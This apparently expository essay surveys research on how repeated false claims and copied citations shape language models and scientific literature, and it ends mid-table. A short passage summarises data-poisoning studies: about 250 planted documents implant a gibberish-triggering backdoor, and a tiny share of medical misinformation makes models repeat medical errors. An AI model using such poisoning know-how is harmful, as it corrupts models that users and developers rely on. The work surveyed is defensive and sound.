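A second experiment failed in the same way. Krestnikov used a single false rule that took its errors from a table, and made the rule more complicated by lengthening the table from 1 entry to 64. At 86 million parameters, the right answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when the comparison included only the wrong answer in the corpus, but not when it included every wrong answer the rule could have produced. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that models favour the truth more strongly as the false rule gets more complicated, and now treats compression only as a motivation for the work.

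A further experiment suggests that predictability matters more than complexity. It used models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and about 17 possible wrong answers to each problem. When the wrong answer in the corpus was picked at random, the right answer's share was 54.5–56.8%. When a digit in the problem determined the wrong answer, so that a model could learn which one to expect, the share fell to 43.1–44.7%. Even then, the right answer remained more probable than the wrong answer in the corpus. Krestnikov cannot tell whether the models had moved towards the false system or had become less certain of the arithmetic.

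This is one author's work on models far smaller than commercial ones, and nearly all of it concerns machine-generated mathematics. The right answer's advantage over varied errors appears on both main corpora only at 86 million parameters. The finding about coherent errors also has an unexplained exception. The second withdrawn experiment began with a single false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution, and the right answer did have an advantage over that rule, with a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters.

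Krestnikov also tested ordinary text by swapping names consistently throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan". After training on equal amounts of original and altered text, models gave the original paragraph the higher probability 46–49% of the time. This pairwise test is fair because each paragraph has only one altered version. Replacing names at random would create too many possible paragraphs to add up their probabilities, so the effect of random replacement remains untested outside mathematics.

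### Separate mistakes scatter, copied mistakes line up

Mass splitting makes the pairwise test a poor measure of whether training favours truth, but it helps people who ask a chatbot questions, because a chatbot gives one answer, often the most likely one. Suppose 100 texts answer a question and only 40 of them are right. If the other 60 are spread evenly over six wrong answers, a model that matches these frequencies gives each wrong answer a probability of 10%, and the right answer is the most likely at 40%. If all 60 give the same wrong answer, that answer gets 60% and the model repeats it.

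People who err independently tend to give different wrong answers, at least when there are many ways to go wrong. If a question has m equally tempting wrong answers, two writers who err independently give the same one with probability 1/m, whereas a writer who copies a mistake always repeats it. Copying therefore concentrates errors on one wrong answer, making it more frequent relative to the correct answer than it would be if the same number of writers had erred independently.

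Krestnikov's results show how much this can matter. In models with 3.5 million parameters, when 80% of the solutions in the corpus were wrong, the right answer was still more probable than a sampled wrong one in 64% of pairs if the errors varied, though this figure comes from a single training run. If the errors followed one false rule, the right answer won fewer than 10% of pairs. The rule's advantage grew quickly with its share of the corpus:

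| Share of solutions that follow the false rule | Pairs in which the false answer is more probable |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 90.4% |

A false rule thus needs only a moderate majority to win most comparisons, while varied errors needed a much larger one. With four different wrong solutions for every right one, a model with 86 million parameters gave the right answer 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone. The remaining 64% was spread over about eight wrong answers, or roughly 8% each.

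The difference also appeared when the models generated solutions, choosing the most likely next character at each step. When the corpus had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the largest of the small models solved 52.8% of problems if the errors varied and 35.5% if they followed one false rule.

Extending Krestnikov's results from false rules to popular misconceptions requires some care. The corpora contain no sources and no copying, so they test what happens when errors agree, regardless of why. A model can also apply a false rule to problems it has never seen, and in that respect the rule resembles a false theory more than a single misquotation. But a widely copied misquotation still has the feature that matters for splitting, because it gives the model one wrong answer to learn rather than twelve.

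People who make mistakes independently can still give the same wrong answer. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so everyone who gets it wrong agrees, and a model that matches the frequency of answers in its training data will follow the majority whether or not the majority copied. People who rely on the same rule of thumb, as in Barnett's chicken example, also make the same mistakes without copying. Conversely, copies can become different as each writer changes a detail.

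### Repeating a falsehood to a trained model

Developers often update a model by continuing its pretraining on newer text. By then the model has usually learned the correct answers to common questions, so a repeated falsehood has to displace them. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) measured how much repetition this takes in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

The researchers chose 52 well-known facts and paired each correct answer with a plausible false one. For the fact that hockey players hit a puck, for example, the false answer was a ball. They then had each answer written into many passages in the style of an encyclopaedia, a news report, a social media post, a forum or an academic paper. In one forum post, a fictional coach explains how to teach beginners to control the ball. The passages with a given false answer differ in wording but repeat the same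 claim, much as people do when they copy a claim in their own words.

When false passages made up 10% of the new training text, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the text was false, and to more than 55% when 90% or all of it was, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. Throughout, roughly a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version. So at 50%, correct answers were still somewhat more common than false ones, probably because of what the models had learned earlier. During training, a model would keep giving the correct answer for a long stretch and then switch abruptly.

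These percentages would not carry over to an ordinary update, because the new training text contained only statements about the chosen facts, whereas a real update mixes each claim with a huge amount of unrelated material. The training also sharply lowered scores on a commonsense test, and after more than 1,000 steps the models' explanations of their false answers often became repeated phrases. But scores on TruthfulQA and a test of helpful and harmless behaviour did not change significantly in six of eight comparisons, so a model can absorb dozens of false facts without a significant change in its scores on these two standard benchmarks.

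### Does the number or the share of false texts matter?

In *Layer of Truth*, the number of false passages rose as the number of true ones fell, so the experiment does not show whether a model responds to the number of false texts or to their share. *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) separates the two for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in a corpus. The researchers trained models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The attack's success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the corpus. About 250 were enough for every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

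A popular misconception probably behaves differently from a secret trigger phrase. Ordinary text contains nothing about the trigger phrase, so adding more of it does not contradict the planted documents. But adding ordinary text to a corpus that contains the puck-and-ball falsehood also adds true statements about hockey pucks. Krestnikov's results are consistent with this, since the false rule did better as its share of the solutions grew. The number of false texts should therefore matter most for obscure claims that nobody has corrected, while their share should matter most for claims that many people discuss. No experiment here tests that distinction directly.

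A false claim's share of the whole corpus can be a misleading guide to its effect. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text), 0.001% is a million tokens, which may be a large part of what the corpus contains about a narrow medical topic. It is more useful for a curator to know what share of the texts about a claim assert it.

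Researchers who measure the effect of false text also have to decide what to ask the model. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on misleading Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The posts combined an inflated count with misleading wording about arson arrests. Models that no longer gave the inflated count still said that people had been arrested for arson. When the researchers varied the count and the wording separately, the misleading wording produced this claim even when the count in the training text stayed at 24. Correcting only the number would therefore leave the misleading story in place, and a test limited to the number would not detect it.

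Tian and Rizoiu also found that a model could answer a factual question correctly and still make a wrong decision that depended on the same fact. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two similar scientists fitted a description containing one decisive fact. Many models chose the wrong scientist even though they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to stronger associations from pretraining, but they did not test this explanation by varying the training data.

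### How style and agreement decide between conflicting texts

When two conflicting versions of a fact appear equally often in the training data, frequency cannot explain why a model favors one of them. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studied what determines the model's choice in such cases. The researchers invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting versions of their birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. Because the people were fictional, nothing in a model's earlier training could show which version was right.

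In each experiment, five short biographies of a person stated one version in one style, and five stated the other version in another style. The researchers trained Meta's LLaMA2-7B on these texts and then gave it pairs of plain sentences, one for each version. They recorded how often the model assigned one version the higher probability.

| Comparison | How often the first style's version was more probable |
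|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1% |
| Good or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |

When Li and colleagues wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, the model still favoured the newspaper's version over the novel's 64.8% of the time, so it was not simply favouring whichever style resembled the test. In the Pythia family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

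A preference for newspaper-style prose can help, since newspapers are usually more reliable about birthdays than novels are. It helps less when a newspaper repeats a popular myth in formal, grammatical prose, because both the style and the repetition then favor the myth.

Li and colleagues suspected that models learn to favour a style because texts in that style tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and began each biography of a fictional person with a phrase naming one of the newspapers as its source. For some people, they added neutral texts that backed one newspaper group or the other. The other people had one biography from each group and no supporting texts, so the model could choose between the versions only by what it had learned about the newspapers.

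The model showed almost no preference when the neutral texts supported the two groups five to five, but when they supported one group nine to one, it favoured that group's version for the remaining people too. It had in effect learned which newspapers to treat as reliable from how often other texts matched them. The method also worked when the only difference between sources was whether a volume number was above or below 1,000.

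The same treatment changed the preference for formal style. The preference for newspapers disappeared when newspapers and novels had equal support, and it reversed when support was nine to one in favour of novels. This suggests that agreement is at least one reason models favour formal text. But Li and colleagues used only synthetic biographies and already pretrained models, and they did not test whether the same process operates during pretraining on real text.

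If repetition causes the error, it could do so in two ways. When a false claim appears on thousands of pages, a model trained on them becomes more likely to reproduce its wording. The model may also learn to favour the sources that carry the claim, including on other subjects. A source that corrected the claim would disagree with most of the corpus and could lose influence as a result.

The nine agreeing texts in this experiment were all rewordings of one invented record, so they amounted to a single independent source. Their agreement still led the model to favour the newspaper they backed. But the texts did not reveal their common origin, so the result does not show that a model would ignore that information if it were available. To find out, researchers would have to vary the number of origins while keeping the number of documents fixed.

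## How does one false claim come to look like many sources?

In the experiments above, researchers wrote the copies themselves. Elsewhere, copies mostly come from writers' ordinary habit of taking a claim from a convenient text and perhaps naming a source for it. One origin can become hundreds of documents this way without anyone lying. Scholarly papers are the best place to study the process because they usually cite sources for their claims, so others can trace the claims back.

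### Citing without reading

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found only four reasonably well documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction was rare in such patients. The letter did not cover people who take opioids at home for months or years.

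In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017) found 608 later articles that cited Porter and Jick's letter. Two reviewers independently assessed how each article presented it. Of these articles, 439 (72.2%) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) didn't mention that the patients it described had been in hospital. Eleven other letters that the journal published around the same time had a median of 11 citations. Citations of Porter and Jick rose after the long-acting opioid OxyContin came onto the market in 1995. One article, which CBS News quoted, described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction".

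The false claim that addiction is rare in long-term treatment came from people who cited Porter and Jick's letter, not from the letter itself. A fact-checker who traced the claim to the letter and checked only that could find the letter's figures accurate and see no reason to remove it.

Leung and colleagues can't show how many of these authors had read the letter. Its first sentence includes the word "hospitalized", so anyone who had read it could have known the setting. Some authors may have read it and left the setting out. But the journal's full archive went online only in 2010, and before that a reader needed the printed issue. Leung and colleagues believe that the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by reassuring doctors, but their count doesn't establish this because it doesn't measure what doctors read or how it changed their prescribing.

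Peer review catches few such errors. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 reviewers for conferences on AI and human–computer interaction, who checked only some of a paper's citations and gave the task low priority. The researchers also examined the reviewer guidelines of six conferences, and none explained how to judge whether a cited work supports the sentence that cites it. Reviewers also have more citations to check than they used to. The average paper at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, had about 15 citations in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024.

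### How much meaning one retelling loses

The opioid letter is an extreme case. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) measures how closely citations usually match their sources, using about 13 million pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair reports a finding from a single earlier paper, and the other is the best-matching sentence from that paper's results and conclusions. A model trained on annotated scientific claims scored each pair from 1, for completely different claims, to 5, for identical ones. Most pairs scored around 3.5. Scores were higher when researchers cited their own work, recent work, work in their own field or free-to-read papers.

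The researchers then looked for what they call a telephone effect, after the game in which players whisper a message from one to the next. They found about 50,000 pairs of papers from the same year and field that cited the same claim from the same original. In each pair, one paper cited only the original, while the other also cited an intermediary that had cited the original. Papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on average, and when the intermediary had reported the original less faithfully, the later paper tended to do so too.

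A difference of 0.06 is small on a scale from 1 to 5. The true effect may be larger, because this design treats an author who took a claim from a review but cited only the original as having used the original directly. It may also be smaller, because papers that cite intermediaries could differ from the others in ways that year and field don't capture. The correlation between the two papers' scores doesn't show that one affects the other, since a finding that is hard to summarise would lower both. Chen and colleagues add that a low score doesn't necessarily mean a miscitation, since an author may legitimately generalise a finding or combine it with others.

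Hand checks give a better idea of how often citations mislead. Chen and colleagues cite a check of 3,347 claims in leading psychology journals that found about 19% left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the cited work. If each retelling independently carried that risk, about 47% of claims would be distorted after three retellings. But a writer who goes back to the original instead of trusting the previous retelling can correct the distortion.

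### Reviews that cite reviews

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one claim through the literature on inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures those fibres. Many specialists treated this as likely or established, and it guided research and treatment trials.

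Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, and retrieved 766 English-language papers that might mention β amyloid or two related molecules in connection with muscle disease. Of these, 242 discussed the molecules in inclusion body myositis. From each of the 242, he extracted every statement about the claim and every citation offered for it. He classified the papers by whether they contained relevant data, reviewed the disease, described experiments on animals or cell cultures, or did something else. He also marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with data. Greenberg then represented the papers as points in a network, with 675 citations as arrows between them.

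He then ranked the papers with a method also used to rank web pages. It gives each paper two scores, one as an authority and one as a guide. A paper is a good authority if good guides cite it, and a good guide if it cites good authorities, so a computer updates the two scores in turn until they settle. Of the ten top-ranked papers, four were papers with data, five were on animal or cell experiments and one was a review. All ten supported the claim.

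The four data papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. They didn't give the number of affected muscle fibres, and their chemical tests couldn't reliably distinguish β amyloid from its larger precursor protein. Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in all. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical tissue sample contains thousands of fibres. Two more of the six came from the laboratory that produced the four supportive papers. It had found the precursor protein and its genetic transcript in regenerating muscle from patients with every other muscle disease it tested, so these molecules were not specific to inclusion body myositis.

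Almost nobody cited the contrary data, as the table shows. Greenberg calls this citation bias. A path is a chain of one or more citations that leads from one paper to another.

| | For the claim | Against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 214 citations to these data papers | 94% | 6% |
| Citations to data in 17 papers on animal or cell experiments | 31 | 1 |
| All supportive or critical citations by 2007 | 636 | 21 |
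| Citation paths by 2007 | 220,553 | 28 |

The number of paths is so large because of what Greenberg calls amplification, in which authors support a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it. Suppose a review cites four data papers and fifty later papers cite only the review. The fifty papers add 200 paths to the data. If ten further papers cite each of the fifty, they add another 2,000 paths, though no one has run a new experiment. In the real network, supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while supportive paths grew 777-fold. One review lay on 63% of all paths, and four reviews by the same research group lay on 95%.

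Authors also misreported findings they cited. In one data paper, three of five patients had no β amyloid or precursor protein, and the other two had it in only a few fibres. Three later papers cited these results as confirmation, which Greenberg calls citation diversion. Over ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

Greenberg uses "invention" for facts created through citation. One example is the claim that β amyloid builds up before other damage appears. A data paper had suggested that certain deposits might be an early change. Later papers cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come first, although there had been no new measurements. Greenberg found 27 papers that presented this idea as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact. Nine of their 37 supporting citations were to papers that contained no statement about the order of events. In another form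 of invention, seven papers cited conference abstracts as if they were full papers, which made the results appear peer-reviewed.

The same habits appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg requested 27 funded proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine, eight of which contained citation bias or invention. The nine seemed to be the ones most relevant to the claim, so they don't show how common the problem is in other proposals.

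Greenberg offers several reasons why scientists would behave like this. Researchers who find something can write about it repeatedly, while those who find nothing have little more to say, and in this case they rarely cited their own negative results. Grant reviewers expect a strong hypothesis based on published work, so applicants benefit from repeating the prevailing view. Many authors may not have known about the contrary data, because no review mentioned it. Such an author would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true, and so fits Goldman's description of a follower who adds no evidence.

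To test the role of bias, Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited the contrary data available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities. This result is limited evidence of bias, because papers that receive the same citations as the authorities tend to receive similar scores. The study does show that hundreds of statements rested heavily on one laboratory's data while at least three other laboratories had reported contrary results. A curator who counted papers would have seen near-unanimity. The study doesn't show that the claim is false, because Greenberg did no experiments on muscle.

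### Indexes and magazines

News and reference works carry such claims beyond the specialist literature. *Scientific American* called Porter and Jick's letter an "extensive study" in 1990, and *Time* called it a "landmark study" in 2001. A later writer could cite either magazine, and a reader would see a respected publication and a medical journal apparently agreeing, though the magazine was relying on the journal's one-paragraph letter.

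A reference work can also take its information from the people who consult it. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked the references in papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. One reference, to an article on hardware security supposedly published in 2018, has an entry in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic literature, only because other papers cite it. The team couldn't find the article, and the volume and page numbers don't match the journal's records. They suspect the citing authors were referring to an internal or restricted document. In the same project, 72.6% of the researchers who answered a survey question about preparing references said they mostly used Google Scholar's "Cite" button. An entry can persist without anyone having seen the work if the index takes it from reference lists and authors then copy it from the index.

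Another error in the study had a more definite origin. Sixteen papers cited a real article about AugMix, a method for training image classifiers, under a title it never had. Xu and colleagues found that the citation button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers and their reviews, returned the wrong title, which may be the source of the error. Google Scholar lists 220 citations under the wrong title. These errors concern whether a paper exists or what its title is, which is easier to verify than a claim about medicine or history. An encyclopaedia and a newspaper that rely on each other could keep a factual error in circulation in the same way.

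### Errors that pass through machines

Several scientific papers contain the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which describes a technique that doesn't exist. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* connects the phrase to a 1959 paper printed in two columns. One column contained the word "vegetative" and the next contained "electron microscopy", and software that read straight across the gap joined them.

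Decades later the phrase turned up in papers from Iran. Gizmodo reports that a translation error may have helped bring it back, because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and failures involving AI, dates the papers with the translation mistake to 2017 and 2019. It also says that GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 may reproduce the phrase, and that the models may have picked it up from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages widely used for training. The Conversation's *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (2025) calls the phrase a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce.

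The case is good evidence that an error can pass from text into a model. Some authors may plausibly then have taken the phrase from a chatbot, but none of these accounts identifies a paper where that happened. The phrase's origin is also less certain than the fossil comparison suggests. If the translators made their mistake without having seen the scanned text, the phrase has two independent origins, and a program that counted origins would treat them as independent support for it, even though it is meaningless.

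Language models can also invent references. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, and 14% to 95% of the references were invalid, depending on the model. The models had to produce a fixed number of references on request, so these rates may not apply to ordinary writing. To see how many invalid references reach print, the researchers ran 2.2 million citations from 56,381 conference papers through a program that searched for each title. It flagged 2,530 citations, and assistants who checked these by hand confirmed that 739 were invalid. Of these, 136 had wrong details, and 603 were what the researchers call ghost citations, references to works that nobody could find.

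That is about one invalid citation in 3,000, and 1.07% of the papers contained at least one. The program checked only titles, so it would have missed an invented reference with a title close to a real one. From 2020 to 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers contained an invalid citation, and in 2025 the share rose to 1.61%. Xu and colleagues suspect AI writing tools that draft whole sections and their references, but they acknowledge that the timing alone doesn't establish the cause. Some untraceable works may also be real but poorly indexed.

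A ghost citation adds a false link, so a sentence with three references, one of them invented, appears to have more support than it has. A program that counted distinct cited works would count the invented one too. For now, most invented references probably remain isolated. When Xu and colleagues repeated their requests, models returned the same valid references much more consistently than the same invented ones. Invented references therefore vary, like the errors in Krestnikov's experiments, while a copied error accumulates under one title. The most repeated invalid reference in the study was the wrong title for AugMix, a real paper.

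### Following citations back

A curator can use a citation network like Greenberg's to trace the support for a claim. The curator starts from each paper that asserts the claim and follows the citations it gives for that claim until reaching a paper that cites no other source for it. Someone then reads that paper to see whether it contains data, a hypothesis or nothing relevant. Grouping the papers that contain data by laboratory gives a rough count of origins.

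Sometimes a chain of citations leads to no data at all. The term "pseudoaddiction" entered the medical literature in 1989 to describe patients who seem addicted to opioids but supposedly just need more pain relief. In *Pseudoaddiction*, Greene and Chambers (2015) found 224 articles that discussed the idea by 2014. Only 18 contributed to it or questioned it, on anecdotal or theoretical grounds, and none tested it empirically. Weakly supported claims can also reinforce each other. One of the citations of the 1980 letter that Chen and colleagues use as an example comes from a 1999 article about pseudoaddiction.

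Following links backwards finds only what somebody cited. The six papers with contrary data were nearly isolated in Greenberg's network, and he found them because he began with a broad search for the topic. A program that started from the popular reviews and followed their references would have found the supportive laboratory's papers and missed most of the contrary ones.

A citation also doesn't record how its author found the work. Someone who takes a claim from a review and copies the review's reference appears in the network as if they had read the original. Repeated misprints in reference lists suggest that such copying is common. A hundred links to the original may therefore come from one careful reader and ninety-nine people who copied the reference.

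A citation link alone also doesn't show whether a paper supports the source, criticizes it or merely mentions it. Fang and colleagues report that Google Scholar listed more than 1,700 citations of the 1980 letter by September 2026. Many recent authors probably cite it as a cautionary tale, since Leung and colleagues had already found that approving citations were becoming much less common. Greenberg could tell supporting citations from the rest because he read the sentence around each one. Language models could do some of this reading, although Fang and colleagues think current AI tools cannot verify whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. *Micropublications* proposes a more direct solution, a format for biomedical papers in which authors link each claim to the specific claims, data and methods that support it. That would help with papers written in the format, but not with the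 existing literature.

Two laboratories that never cite each other can still make the same error if they use the same unreliable chemical test. Even a perfect citation network would not show this kind of dependence, because it involves no copying.

Most text in a web corpus has no citations. A health blog may take a paragraph from a magazine without saying so, and a propaganda operation such as the Pravda network has little reason to disclose that its sites share material. Hyperlinks are a poor substitute for citations, since a page may link to another for navigation, advertising or ridicule, and pages with many incoming links may only be popular. A curator has to compare the text of two such pages, including any mistakes they have in common, to find out whether they share an origin.

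## Can copying be detected when sources do not declare it?

A curator can often detect undeclared copying by looking for mistakes that sources share. Writers who err separately tend to make different mistakes, so a shared one is strong evidence that one writer copied the other or that both copied a third source. Agreement on a true claim is much weaker evidence of copying.

Researchers have turned this idea into methods that estimate which sources copied which and how much a copier's agreement should count. The methods can work well on tables of simple facts, such as who wrote each book, but ordinary prose is much harder.

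### What repeated misprints reveal

Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, used misprints to estimate how often scientists copy a reference from another paper's reference list. They studied twelve famous physics papers. One, a 1973 article by Kosterlitz and Thouless, had been cited 4,301 times by late 2002, and 196 of those citations gave a wrong volume, page or year. The 196 citations contained only 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

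Coincidence is a poor explanation for this. The volume, page and year of each paper in the study have between 8 and 11 digits in total, so there are at least 72 ways to get a single digit wrong. If 196 authors had each made a single-digit error independently, and every error were equally likely, each misprint would have appeared about two or three times.

To estimate the amount of copying, Simkin and Roychowdhury count the first appearance of each misprint as a new error and the other 151 as copies. Authors therefore copied each misprint 151/45 times on average, or about 3.4 times. Someone who copies a reference doesn't know whether it contains a misprint, so authors should copy correct references about as often. Each reference that an author took from the original paper then leads to about 3.4 copies, and the share of references that came from the original is

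1 / (1 + 3.4) ≈ 0.23.

The estimated share of citations that were not copied is the number of different misprints divided by the total number of misprints, 45/196, or about 0.23. Allowing for authors who add new misprints while copying lowers the estimate to 0.22. The same formula gives estimates between 0.11 and 0.58 for the twelve papers, and Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that scientists copy about 70–90% of their citations.

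An author may read a paper and still copy the citation from someone else's reference list. Simkin and Roychowdhury call a copier a "non-reader" but admit that nobody can rigorously prove that copiers did not read the paper. An author who repeats their own misprint in several papers also makes copying look more common than it is. The twelve papers were famous, because only famous papers collect enough misprints to analyse, so the percentages may not hold for other papers.

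The estimate infers a general habit of copying from a few errors. Fewer than 5% of the citations to the 1973 article contained a misprint, and the rest showed no visible sign of copying. The misprints can still indicate how common copying was among the rest, as long as people are as likely to copy a correct reference as an incorrect one.

### From shared errors to a probability of copying

Misprints show how much copying there is in total, but a curator also needs to know which sources copied. In *Data Fusion*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) describe a method for identifying them and illustrate it with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. The false entries are in italics.

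| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | *Berkeley* | MIT | MIT | *MS* |
| Dewitt | MSR | MSR | *UWisc* | *UWisc* | *UWisc* |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR |
| Carey | UCI | *AT&T* | *BEA* | *BEA* | *BEA* |
| Halevy | Google | Google | *UW* | *UW* | *UW* |

Source 4 copied everything from Source 3, and Source 5 copied from Source 3 with some changes. Because of these copies, a majority vote gives the wrong answer for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. The amount of agreement does not reliably show which sources copied, since Sources 1 and 2 also agree on three of the five researchers, though neither copied.

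The method compares how likely the observed agreement is with and without copying. Let a be a source's accuracy, the probability that an entry it gives is true. Suppose that each question has n false answers and that a source that errs is equally likely to give any of them. For two independent sources X and Y, the probabilities for a single question are then

- same true answer: a_X × a_Y
- same false answer: (1 − a_X)(1 − a_Y)/n
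- different answers: whatever remains.

The division by n is what makes a shared error improbable.

Now suppose Y copies each answer from X with probability c and otherwise answers independently. When Y copies, the two sources agree, and their answer is true with probability a_X. The probability that they give the same true answer becomes c × a_X + (1 − c) × a_X × a_Y, and the probability that they give the same false answer changes in the corresponding way. They can differ only when Y doesn't copy, so the probability of different answers is multiplied by 1 − c.

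Dividing each probability under copying by the one under independence shows how strongly an observation favours copying. X's accuracy cancels out. The last column gives the ratios for c = 0.8, n = 5 and a copier that is right 40% of the time.

| What X and Y give | Factor in favour of "Y copied X" | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | 1 − c + c/a_Y | 2.2 |
| The same false answer | 1 − c + cn/(1 − a_Y) | 6.9 |
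| Different answers | 1 − c | 0.2 |

Sources 3 and 4 share two true answers and three false ones, and each is right about two researchers in five. Multiplying the factors gives 2.2² × 6.87³, or about 1,567, whichever of the two is the copier. Before looking at the data, Dong and colleagues give independence a probability of 0.5 and copying in each direction 0.25. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Sources 3 and 4 are independent is then

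0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25 × 1,567 + 0.25 × 1,567) ≈ 0.0006.

Sources 1 and 2 share three true answers and differ on two. Dong and colleagues set their accuracies at 0.97 and 0.6. If Source 2 copied Source 1, the factor is 1.53³ × 0.2², or about 0.144. If Source 1 copied Source 2, it is 1.025³ × 0.2², or about 0.043. The probability that they are independent is therefore

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25 × 0.144 + 0.25 × 0.043) ≈ 0.91.

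Dong and colleagues calculate the probability only for this second pair and, with some rounding, get 0.92. Their text gives c as 0.2, but their arithmetic uses 0.8. With c = 0.2 throughout, the probability of independence would be about 0.56 for Sources 1 and 2 and about 0.04 for Sources 3 and 4. The method would still correctly flag Sources 3 and 4, but it would give much weaker support for the independence of Sources 1 and 2.

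The two factors for Sources 1 and 2 are also evidence about which source might have copied the other. Everything they share is true, which is normal for Source 1 but better than Source 2's usual accuracy. If either source copied, it was therefore more likely Source 2. The table doesn't show whether Source 3 copied Source 4 or the reverse, because their entries are identical. This hardly matters for the vote, as long as the method counts only one of them in full.

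### Discounting a copier's vote

Once it has the probabilities of copying, the method counts the sources one at a time. It reduces each source's vote according to how likely the source is to have taken its answer from one already counted. If a source has copied an earlier one with probability p, its vote is worth 1 − cp, where c is the fraction of a copier's entries that the model assumes were copied. If there are several earlier sources, these factors are multiplied together. When c = 0.8, a source that definitely copied one earlier source gets a fifth of a vote.

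In the five-source table, Source 3 keeps nearly its full vote, while Source 4's vote counts as about 0.2 and Source 5's as about 0.04. When all three give the same answer, that answer gets about 1.2 votes. Sources 1 and 2 together have about 1.9, which is enough to correct the entries for Dewitt and Halevy. Carey's entry stays wrong because only Source 1 gives the true answer, and its one vote is less than 1.2.

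Carey's employer can be recovered only by giving accurate sources more weight. A source with accuracy a multiplies the relative probability of its answer by na/(1 − a). This comes to about 162 for Source 1, 7.5 for Source 2 and 3.3 for Source 3. If only these three sources existed, the probability that Carey works at UCI would be

162 / (162 + 7.5 + 3.3 + 3) ≈ 0.92,

where the final 3 stands for the three false answers that nobody gave. The full method combines accuracy with copying by applying the discount to the logarithm of each source's weight. Adding Sources 4 and 5 with their discounts leaves the probability at about 0.92.

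These calculations assumed that the accuracy of each source and the truth of each entry were known. Usually neither is known, and estimating one requires an estimate of the other. Truth discovery, a branch of database research, infers both together. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which three sources list the birthplaces of six politicians. Two of them list Kenya for Barack Obama, so a majority vote picks Kenya. The third lists Hawaii, and its entries for the other politicians agree with the other sources more often. A truth-discovery method therefore gives the third source more weight and picks Hawaii.

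Dong and colleagues solve the circular problem by repetition. Their program starts by giving every source the same accuracy and every answer the same probability. In each round, it estimates which sources copied which, uses the discounted votes to update the probability of each answer, and then sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its answers. It stops when the accuracies no longer change or when the chosen answers begin to alternate between two versions.

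Repeating the analysis can correct a wrong first result. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which ten invented sources list the capitals of five US states. For the state of New York, three sources give Albany, three give New York and three give Buffalo. After the first round, the false answer "New York" has a probability of 0.84 and Albany has 0.07. By the fifth round, Albany has 0.94 and "New York" has 0.02. The sources that gave "New York" also shared a wrong capital for New Jersey, which marked them as likely copiers, while the sources that gave Albany were more accurate on other states.

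### Tests on books, flights and weather

Dong and colleagues tested their method on computer-science books listed on AbeBooks.com. The data contained 24,364 listings of 1,263 books from 877 online bookshops, with an average of about four different author lists per book. For 100 randomly chosen books, they took the correct authors from the cover and checked how often each method chose exactly the right list.

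| Method | Correct author lists | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% | 0.2 |
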